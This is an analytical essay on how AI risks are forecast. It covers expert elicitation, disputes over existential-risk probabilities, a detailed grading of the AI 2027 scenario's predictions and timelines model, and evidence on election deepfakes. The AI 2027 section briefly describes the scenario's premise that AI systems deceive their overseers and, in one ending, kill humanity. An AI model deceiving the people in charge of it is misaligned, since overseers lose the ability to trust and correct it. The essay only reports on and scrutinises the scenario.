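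*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier study by some of the SaferAI researchers, points out that the American nuclear regulator uses expert elicitation to estimate the risks of power stations. This precedent is only partly reassuring. Engineers know a reactor's parts and can list most of the ways they fail, yet the American report of 1975 still put the rate of core damage far too low. A general-purpose AI model has no such list of parts, and people use it in places its makers never considered.

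Experts may also have no relevant experience. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 specialists rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. They judged that 18 of the 24 had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and organisations took no new measures. For AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, their average estimate was 21.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 16.9 to 26.4.

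That interval describes how precisely the study measured the panel's average opinion. Surveying another thousand experts with similar views would narrow it without adding any information about AI. Treating the study's figures as measurements would be the guru fallacy. Saeri and colleagues say that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated against real events.

The definition of a catastrophe is also broader than its everyday meaning. It includes financial losses of more than $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths. Cybercrime already does damage estimated in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so a large increase in ordinary fraud could count. An expert who pictured a financial loss might have given the same answer as one who pictured a pandemic.

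The answers also look high when combined. If the 18 risks were independent, a 10 per cent chance of each would mean an 85 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030. They are not independent, because the categories overlap and an AI that helps somebody design a biological weapon, for instance, belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Still, experts who rate one risk at a time may not notice what their answers imply together, as happened in Tetlock's exercise on the future of Canada.

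Researchers do not yet agree on how best to combine experts' answers with other evidence. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI tells developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, report that nobody has settled what that is. They compare SaferAI's method with one that Jackson helped to develop. The second method starts from a threshold that a government considers intolerable and estimates the probability of crossing it using a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which uncertain facts influence others.

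Such a network can include defences and show how one fact changes the odds of another, but it needs a probability for every combination of influences, and the number of combinations grows very fast as influences are added. A standard network also cannot represent feedback, such as when companies improve their defences after an attack and criminals then change their methods. SaferAI's simpler models need far fewer probabilities because they assume that many quantities are independent, but Jackson and colleagues say this assumption is rarely justified.

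### Experiments on technologies that don't exist yet

Some links in a scenario depend on how people would react, and researchers can test those reactions before the technology arrives. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose simulating a future technology, assigning participants to different versions of it, and measuring what they think and do. The researchers want to provide some evidence about a technology's effects while the technology is still easy to steer.

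Their best-known example concerns driverless cars. From 2016 they and their colleagues described crashes in which a car could not avoid killing somebody, and asked participants whom it should spare. People wanted cars in general to save as many lives as possible, but wanted to buy one that protected its passengers. A later online version, the Moral Machine, collected more than 40 million decisions from around the world, which differed between cultures. Other researchers had participants experience the drive in virtual reality instead of reading about it.

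Another series of experiments studied how people treat machines that pursue their own interests. Participants played repeated games in which both sides do well if they cooperate, but each can gain by cheating. They cooperated less with well-meaning machines than with people, because they thought it acceptable to exploit a machine. This finding is more useful now that companies let AI agents deal with customers.

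In the fraud example, an experiment could estimate the success rate. Researchers could simulate an office in which some clerks get a call from a stranger and others get a call in a copy of their director's voice, then count how many in each group send the money. This would be much better evidence than an expert's guess. It would not measure the number of attempts, because that depends on criminals, who are unlikely to take part in a study.

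The method depends on participants behaving as they would in a future they have never experienced. Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge that people are poor at predicting their own feelings even in situations they know well. A clerk may trust a copied voice at first but stop doing so after colleagues lose money to one. An experiment that lasts an afternoon would miss that change and any new rules companies introduced.

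Even a sound finding may not apply if the technology arrives in a different form. By 2024 Waymo was running a driverless taxi service in San Francisco, but customers still could not buy a fully autonomous car. The conflict between what people want as citizens and what they want as customers matters less when they hire a ride and the company chooses the software.

Rahwan and colleagues accept that some effects are too large to study in a laboratory, such as how driverless cars would change where people live. For the same reason, experiments cannot test most of what matters in a scenario about human extinction. Researchers could test whether people obey a persuasive machine, and some have already studied obedience to a robot boss, but they couldn't test how governments and armies would respond to a machine taking power.

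### Are existential-risk probabilities too unreliable for policy?

For extinction, then, analysts have no baseline, few experiments and no past cases, but many people still give probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both worked on the marginal risk framework, argue that governments should not rely on these estimates. They say a government must be able to justify restrictions to the people it restricts, and they see only three ways to justify a probability.

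An inductive estimate starts from similar past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's accidents from the records of other drivers, and choosing different records might change the estimate by about 20 per cent. People have compared AI risk to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

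A deductive estimate starts from a theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases. They can also calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests. No theory of this kind covers technological progress and government. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but even if they are right, that doesn't show whether people could control it. Carlsmith's estimate is structured as a deduction, but each of its six probabilities is a judgement and isn't derived from a theory.

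That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as guesses. Their main evidence is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction, spent months trying to persuade one another. These were their estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
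|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The upper quartile of the experts' estimates is at least 100 times the lower quartile of the superforecasters'. Few participants changed their minds, although they were offered money to persuade others.

Narayanan and Kapoor explain why the superforecasters' record is weak evidence of how accurately they forecast rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1 per cent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand. Since hardly any events are that rare, the two would have almost the same average score. By their calculation, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart with one common scoring rule, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

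Those figures are for two forecasters who answer different questions. If they answered the same questions, most of the random variation would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough. That is still far more than anyone has made, so the conclusion is the same.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to study its dangers or take up forecasting. They mention that there are also reasons the estimates might be too low, but set these aside, arguing that the burden of proof is on those who want restrictions. That is a reasonable view in politics, but it does not show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

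The strongest reply is that nobody can avoid estimating the risk, because every decision about it implies a probability. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster costing $1 trillion. A minister who rejects it because of its cost is acting as if the chance of the disaster were below 0.1 per cent, whether or not she names a figure. If she does name one, other people can challenge it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can estimate existential risk, but they also write that restricting AI development is likely to increase it. That claim depends on comparing the risk with restrictions to the risk without them.

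Words also give less information than numbers about how likely someone thinks a risk is. Narayanan and Kapoor report that Lina Khan, then chair of the American Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15 per cent. They take this to show that people interpret the same number very differently. But if she had only called herself an optimist, nobody would have known that her estimate was that high.

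An explicit number is therefore better than a hidden one, provided that its author gives the reasons for it and does not present it as a measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this position, since they praise the tournament for publishing the participants' reasoning and object most to surveys that report only an average. Forecasters can also misreport what they asked. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first report on a new panel, described in *Introducing LEAP*, after readers noticed a mistake in how it presented a question that involved predicting other people's answers.

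Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasts of AI milestones, where forecasters can build up a record. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts and superforecasters nearly agreed on when AI would outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens this century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. In 2022, by contrast, the two groups' median estimates of the probability of extinction differed by a factor of eight.

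The comparison is rough because the two panels answered different questions almost four years apart, but it suggests that the groups disagree more about what capable AI will do than about when it will arrive. A follow-up to the 2022 tournament also traced much of the dispute to participants' general views of the world. More data on computing power would not settle such a disagreement. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and have the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI risk.

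How much the disagreement matters depends on the decision. Someone who puts the chance of the trillion-dollar disaster at 0.4 per cent and someone who puts it at 3 per cent should both pay $1 billion for a safeguard that would prevent it. If the safeguard cost $10 billion, only the second should pay, and the two would have to examine each other's reasons.

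## What does the record of AI 2027 show about detailed scenarios?

Forecasters can build a track record only by publishing claims that others can check, and most AI scenarios contain few of these. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) contains many, including dates and figures for revenue, computing power and test scores. It was published on 3 April 2025, so by December 2026 readers can compare much of it with what happened.

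### How the story was written

AI 2027 follows an invented company, OpenBrain, which uses each of its AI models to speed up the research behind the next. Early in 2027 its models take over all its programming, and by the end of the year they are far more capable than any human. Meanwhile the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and tries to catch up. The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain presses on, and in mid-2030 the AI kills humanity with biological weapons. The "slowdown" ending is more hopeful.

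Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project to produce AI 2027. His co-authors included Eli Lifland, who ranks first all-time in RAND's forecasting contest, and Scott Alexander, a blogger who rewrote the team's text to make it more engaging. They wrote the first few months, then repeatedly asked what would happen next until they reached the end. They then discarded that draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 readers.

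The AI 2027 team says that it aimed for accurate prediction, not a particular ending. This describes the race ending better than the slowdown ending, which the team added to show how things could go well from roughly the same starting point. The slowdown ending is therefore closer to a normative scenario, and its inclusion doesn't imply that the team thought the two endings equally likely.

Kokotajlo and colleagues defend the amount of detail in AI 2027 by arguing that writing out the whole picture makes authors notice questions they would otherwise have missed, and that concrete claims let other people work out years later who was right. They call their task impossible, like predicting the course of a third world war, but still think it worth attempting. They also point to a scenario that Kokotajlo published in August 2021, which anticipated American limits on chip exports and training runs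 costing $100 million but, by their own account, also got many things wrong. However, each event added to a scenario makes it less likely, while often making it easier to believe.

### The date in the title

Most of the people behind AI 2027 expected its main events to happen later than 2027. Their supporting research includes a forecast of the first "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming that a leading company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. In the story it arrives in March 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, built two models of the date and then adjusted the results for factors that the models left out, such as politics. They also asked three professional forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company. The table gives the median dates:

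| Forecaster | Model based on task length | Model based on benchmarks | Overall forecast | 80% range of overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| FutureSearch | none | 2032 | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

Kokotajlo and colleagues set the story in 2027 because they thought it was the most likely single year. The most likely year can come well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives 10 per cent to 2026, 20 per cent to 2027, 15 per cent to 2028 and 10 per cent to 2029, and spreads the rest thinly over later decades. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2029, because that is when the running total passes 50 per cent.

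Writing a story one period at a time also tends to produce early dates. For example, a project might have five steps that each usually take four months but sometimes take more than a year, averaging six months. A writer who always picks the most likely next event will have the project finish in 20 months, though it would take 30 on average.

The team added a note about the difference to its website in November 2025, but a note can't easily correct the impression a title gives. That month Kokotajlo said he expected AGI later than it arrives in the story, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took this as a retraction. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus also made a dated prediction of his own, without giving a probability. He declared that AGI would not arrive during President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029.

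### The dispute over the model

The simpler of the two models extends a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and then measures how long a task a model can complete. In early 2025 the best model succeeded 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take a person 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that this length, known as the time horizon, was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of ten years, while Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough.

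It takes about 16 doublings to get from 15 minutes to ten working years. At 4.5 months each, they would take six years and end in 2031. Lifland gave this constant pace a 45 per cent chance, and gave the same chance to a faster curve on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. On that curve, *n* doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, so 16 of them take about three years and end in 2028. The choice of curve moves the date by three years, without counting any help from AI with the research.

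A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) and pointed out that on the faster curve, the doublings can never take more than 45 months in total, however many a superhuman coder needs. The time horizon on that curve becomes infinite around the start of 2029, even if AI could initially manage only tasks that take a person a nanosecond.

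Lifland and Jurkovic's simulation also left out the curve they had fitted to AI scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and instead used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgement. A graph that the team shared to illustrate its forecast did not come from the model. METR's trend rested on only 11 data points. titotal drew six curves through them, each of which arguably fits if one accepts some excuse for the points it misses. Depending on the curve, the superhuman coder arrives anywhere from the following year to never.

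Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty, agreed that the graph was unrepresentative and dropped one of their arguments for the faster curve. They still disagreed on the main point, arguing that past data can't settle how progress will change once AI does much of the research, so forecasters have to use judgement. Their revised model still put the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 at 25 to 40 per cent. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes titotal's work but finds that it sometimes demands too close a match with past data.

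Lifland and Kokotajlo have a point, because extending the old trend unchanged is also a judgement. But titotal is right about the impression the model gave. It looked like a measurement because it was a simulation, but it mostly combined the opinions of two people. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuition.

They also disclosed a bug in how the code handled the speed-up from AI-assisted research. In their example, research halfway to a superhuman coder should have run 1.87 times as fast as without AI, but the code made it run 3.06 times as fast. The bug shifted the median date by about nine months. The AI Futures Project's replacement, *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had.

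FutureSearch (2025) reached its later date without finding any of these errors, working within the same framework but expecting the remaining obstacles to take longer. For example, an AI coder has to learn to work from a vague description, without tests that show whether the program is right. Jurkovic thought this would take three months at 2024's rate of progress, Lifland six months and the FutureSearch forecasters 18 months. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* explains that even on a well-defined project, somebody has to decide which approach to try first, which agent does what and how to put the results together. FutureSearch also expected commercial distractions and governments to slow the companies down.

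### How the grade depends on the grader

In February 2026 the team marked its own predictions for the previous year. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses each result as a pace, where 100 per cent means that events kept up with the story and 50 per cent that they moved half as fast. Some of the results were:

| Prediction | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
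| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A company reaches a valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The SWE-bench miss is larger than it looks because the best score was already 72 per cent when the team made its prediction. Models gained 2.5 percentage points instead of the 13 the team expected.

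The team estimated overall progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace by averaging the predictions within each category and then combining the categories. Treating all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. For example, if all seven were exactly on schedule and the other eight, two in each of four categories, were at 55 per cent, the average of the 15 predictions would be 76 per cent, but the average of the five categories would be 64.

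The team prefers the lower figure because it is less sure what models will do with a given amount of computing power than how much computing power there will be. That reason is sensible, and the choice doesn't flatter the team. Still, both figures can be quoted truthfully, so a supporter could choose 84 per cent and a critic 65 per cent.

These figures lead to different dates. In the story, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The team calculated that at 65 per cent of the story's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The same calculation at 84 per cent gives a period between about May 2027 and mid-2028.

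Progress on METR's time horizon ran at 66 per cent of the pace predicted in the graph that the team published in 2025. But that graph contained an error, and progress ran at 104 per cent of the pace that the team's model implied. The same test results can therefore show that the prediction was far too fast or almost exactly right, depending on the comparison. The published graph is the fairer standard for judging the team's record, because readers saw it and the team could not adjust it afterwards, but the corrected path is more useful for judging whether the underlying idea was sound.

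The wording of a grade can affect how accurate a forecast seems. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review from that autumn, found that everything the scenario predicted for August or earlier had happened by the end of September, and concluded that progress was about one month behind. Five months of predicted progress had taken six, so the same result could be stated as 83 per cent of the predicted pace, which sounds worse.

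The team graded itself again in August 2026. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, but they had removed the predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power. The rise from 65 per cent doesn't by itself show that AI had sped up, because the removed predictions included the SWE-bench miss as well as some successes. They acknowledged two failures. The scenario had China merging its AI projects in mid-2026, which did not happen, and the largest error was about how prominent AI would become in public opinion.

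### What the early predictions can show

Many of the early predictions in AI 2027 were easy. It predicted that in 2025 AI agents would impress people in demonstrations but bungle tasks in practice, and that companies would write documents setting out how their models should behave. Companies were already writing such documents when AI 2027 was published, as AI Futures Project acknowledges.

A successful prediction supports a theory only to the extent that the theory made the outcome more likely than rival views did. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the second half of AI 2027 is right. If the early events were 80 per cent likely on the scenario's view of AI and 70 per cent likely on a sceptic's, seeing them happen should raise her estimate to only about 22 per cent.

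A survey supports this. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed forecasts that 421 people made about AI's progress in 2025. Most had some experience in AI, half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 per cent chance that this would end extremely badly. The table compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
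|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

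People who expected such machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores no more accurately than people who expected them later, so a year of scores did little to show which view was right. Some people expect slow change because they think tests are a poor guide to useful work, so they can predict high scores without contradicting themselves.

The survey and AI 2027 also made similar mistakes. Both were too optimistic about SWE-bench and overestimated how much the public would care about AI, perhaps because people who think about AI all day assume that others do too. AI 2027 did much better on revenue, although it drew on a few months' more information. The survey's revenue baseline was also out of date. But even if respondents had started from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion and tripled it, the fastest growth that many of them assumed, they would have predicted $19.2 billion, still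 far too low.

AI 2027's best prediction so far is probably that training a model to write code would also make it good at hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws in the main operating systems and browsers, and attributed this to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. This happened a few months later than in the story, but the mechanism was the same. The prediction was also less obvious than most of the early ones, since the survey's forecasters underestimated hacking scores by 20 points.

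FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) lists this among several "unnerving" parallels and moves the company's forecast from 2032 to 2031. Some of the other parallels are loose. One compares OpenBrain sidelining employees who sympathise with AI safety to the American defence secretary declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused some of the Pentagon's terms, a decision that a judge blocked. Both involve politics and safety, but OpenBrain gets on well with the government. Anyone who rereads a long story after the events it covers will find resemblances, and FutureSearch admits that it cannot measure how many details were right.

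The contested part of the scenario comes later, when AI takes over AI research, progress accelerates sharply as a result, and the new systems deceive the people in charge of them. Revenue and benchmark scores are weak evidence about whether any of this will happen. The most relevant graded measure was how much AI speeds up research, and it was also among the furthest behind. Second Thoughts, an AI newsletter, noted after the February grading that by the team's own estimate this measure had reached only 17 per cent of the predicted level.

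### From behind schedule to ahead of it

The team moved its forecasts later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. Only table rows with the same milestone are directly comparable. An "automated coder" is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers. A "superhuman AI researcher" could replace the human researchers as well.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
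|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster growth in METR's time horizon and to the success of coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

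The November change followed a report by METR. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its AI was improving roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. They would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, and that this puts events five months ahead of the story.

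In the story, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. That figure can't be compared directly with the 1.7 figure, which is for overall AI progress. The original model assumed that half of AI progress comes from better software and half from more computing power. Under that assumption, making software research 1.9 times as fast makes overall progress only 1.45 times as fast. To make overall progress 1.7 times as fast, AI would have to make software research 2.4 times as fast.

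This is much better evidence for the contested part of the story than revenue is, because sceptics would not have expected it. The team didn't expect it either. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of its model gave a less than 4 per cent chance of a speed-up this large by November. If METR is right, the original story was closer to the truth than the more careful model that replaced it. The original timelines model deserves little credit for that, since its early date was partly the result of a bug.

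But outsiders cannot check the most important figures, because Anthropic redacted them as commercially sensitive. Nobody has found a reliable way to measure how much AI speeds up research. A METR trial found that programmers took longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. A later METR study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff put the speed-up at four times on average. One measure went from 17 per cent of the predicted level to ahead of schedule in less than a year, so either AI is changing very quickly or some of the estimates are poor.

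Naam gives another reason for caution in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Figures from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that on real work, models reach an 80 per cent success rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam calculates that the original AI 2027 graph overstated this task length by a factor of more than 100. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert may be up to ten times as fast. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending may explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

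The team had also named markers for the end of 2026 that are easier to check. One was a leading company with annualised revenue of $55 billion. OpenAI's was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, so it had to grow 2.75 times in a year to reach that level. This is slower than OpenAI's growth in 2025, when its revenue grew about 3.6 times from Epoch AI's estimate of about $5.5 billion at the end of 2024.

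Another marker was a valuation of $2.5 trillion. OpenAI was valued at $500 billion in October 2025, so its valuation would have had to grow fivefold in little more than a year. Investors set a private company's valuation only when they buy its shares, so the stock market listing that Anthropic applied for in October 2026 should give a firmer figure.

The marker for METR's time horizon looks the furthest off. A central version of the original model implied a horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about four hours early in the year, so the figure would have had to double almost five times by December. Even the highest estimate Naam mentions, 30 to 40 hours, is well below 120.

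### Can a scenario change what it describes?

A forecast about people can change what they do. If officials read that China is about to race for superintelligence, they may decide to race first, which makes the scenario more accurate. They may instead slow AI development down, and then the scenario will look like a bad forecast even if it was a good warning. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has assumed in its forecasts that AI develops as fast as is technically possible. This separates the technical question from the political one, but a deliberate slowdown would leave the forecasts untested.

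AI 2027 reached influential people. Almost a million people visited its website in the first few weeks, and team members gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on one in The Guardian, says that Vice President JD Vance seemed to refer to the scenario in a May 2025 interview while discussing the AI race with China. According to Marcus, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was annoyed when Kokotajlo moved his forecast dates later. The AI Futures Project lists Kokotajlo's testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026.

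Marcus goes much further and writes that the United States built its "entire national policy" around the idea of imminent AGI. His evidence is that officials' talking points resembled the scenario's. But Vance played down safety in his Paris speech two months before AI 2027 appeared. The scenario may have strengthened a view that the administration already held, or both may have drawn on what AI companies were saying. Showing that the scenario changed policy would require records of a decision that changed after officials had read AI 2027.

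Marcus also calls such scenarios practically marketing material, because they help AI companies raise money by making AGI seem close. Investors' memos could show whether they do. AI 2027 would be an unusual advertisement, though, because in one of its endings the leading company's AI kills people, including the company's customers, and its authors now want companies to pause.

Markets react faster than governments, so a scenario's influence on them should be easier to detect. In February 2026 Citrini Research, which sells investment analysis, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay written as if in June 2028. In it, AI replaces so many office workers that spending collapses, American unemployment passes 10 per cent and share prices fall by more than a third. Citrini called it a scenario, not a prediction. On the next trading day American shares fell, and shares in some of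 the companies named in the essay, such as DoorDash and American Express, fell sharply. Many news reports blamed the essay.

The fall and its timing are on record, but we can only guess how much of it the essay caused. President Trump had announced higher tariffs that weekend. On the same Monday, Anthropic promoted a tool for updating old business software, and IBM, which earns money from such software, lost about 13 per cent of its market value. Software shares had also been falling for weeks because of worries about AI. An analyst could get a better estimate by comparing the hourly share prices of the companies Citrini named with those of similar companies it left out.

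Even a large effect would not show that the investors who sold believed the story, since some may have sold only because they expected others to. It also would not bring the crisis closer by itself, because in Citrini's story the damage starts when employers replace their staff, and they would need software that can do the work.

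## What happened when predictions of AI's harms and limits could be checked?

AI 2027 graded its own predictions, but few people who warn about AI or dismiss it grade theirs. Others can grade those predictions once enough time has passed. Five well-known predictions, about elections, surveillance, jobs, sexual images and the limits of AI, are now old enough to compare with events.

### Deepfakes and elections

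For years, experts warned that within a year or two AI would let anyone make fake recordings good enough to sway an election. AP's *AI presents political peril for 2024 with threat to mislead voters* (2023) said the danger had arrived, because new tools could copy a voice or create a lifelike image in seconds at almost no cost. The World Economic Forum's *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024) ranked false information, magnified by AI, as the most severe threat of the next two years and warned that it might "radically disrupt electoral processes" in several countries. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to an atomic bomb, according to Calvet-Bademunt.

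The evidence supported the claim that convincing fakes had become cheap to make. But a fake changes an election only if it reaches voters, enough of them believe it, and the belief changes how they vote. The warnings included much less evidence for those steps.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had predicted that AI would not cause a flood of political misinformation, because it makes false material cheaper to produce but not to distribute. After the 2024 elections, they reviewed all 78 cases of political AI use that *Wired* had collected worldwide and published the results in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Knight First Amendment Institute). They found no intent to deceive in 39 cases. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used an AI copy of his own voice to talk to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that making a similar fake without AI would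 have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

People also worried about the quantity of fakes, which that estimate doesn't address. At $300 each, 10,000 fakes would cost $3 million to make by hand and very little with AI. But if somebody had flooded an election with fakes, even an incomplete database would probably contain more than 78 cases. Another list, which covered a slightly longer period, had 133.

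Kapoor and Narayanan were grading their own prediction, so counts by other people are useful. Simon and Altay (2025) collected many of the counts from 2024 in *Don't Panic (Yet)*. Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) added a later count in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* by running a detector over 187,778 posts.

| Election | What people counted | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|
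| India, 2024 | Viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| Bangladesh, 2024 | Content that fact-checkers examined | 1.9% |
| United States, 2024 | Examples of election misinformation | About 6% |
| Worldwide, 2024 | Fact-checked misinformation on Meta's platforms | Under 1% |
| Canada, 2025 | Election-related images on three social media sites | 5.9% |

The rows are not comparable, because a viral message has reached many people and an image on social media may have reached almost nobody. In Canada, 7.9 per cent of the images on X were AI-generated, but they received only 0.5 per cent of the views, and the politically harmful ones among them received 0.1 per cent. In a test, the detector caught 78 per cent of AI images and wrongly flagged 0.8 per cent of real ones, so the true share of AI images across the three sites was probably nearer 6.6 per cent than the 5.9 per cent it flagged. Realistic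 fake news pictures were rare, but they drew more views than most other political fakes.

Neither the number of fakes nor their reach shows whether anyone voted differently. Simon and Altay think few people did, partly because political persuasion seldom works. They cite a review of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. They also argue that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, opinion polls would have differed noticeably from the results. They acknowledge that this rules out a strong effect but not a subtle one. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million, and no poll could detect a shift of that size.

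AI-made advertising was common by the American midterm elections of November 2026. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that the $187 million was more than 3,000 times the amount spent in 2024. *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026), published two months before the vote, reports that 69 per cent of the 164 ads researchers had identified as AI-made carried no disclaimer about AI.

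The researchers say they certainly missed some ads. They explain in Salon's *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026) that they also counted ads in which AI had only improved the picture, so the spending figure does not measure spending on deepfakes alone. Some of the ads were still alarming, such as one that showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Muslim candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America". That ad did carry a disclaimer, according to NDTV's *AI-Generated Political Ads Flood US Midterms, Raising Deepfake Concerns* (2026).

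NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn’t sway voters but they’re probably not going anywhere* (2026) bases its headline claim on the opinions of strategists and analysts, and nobody had measured the ads' effect. The article reports that more than 90 per cent of the money behind the ads supported Republicans, many of whom lost, but those losses are weak evidence that the ads failed. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) found that challengers produced more AI content than incumbents, and challengers usually lose anyway. Its data came from candidates' websites, posts and emails between 2023 and 2025, but television ads may follow the same pattern. Like other advertisers, a campaign could measure an ad's effect by showing it only in randomly chosen districts.

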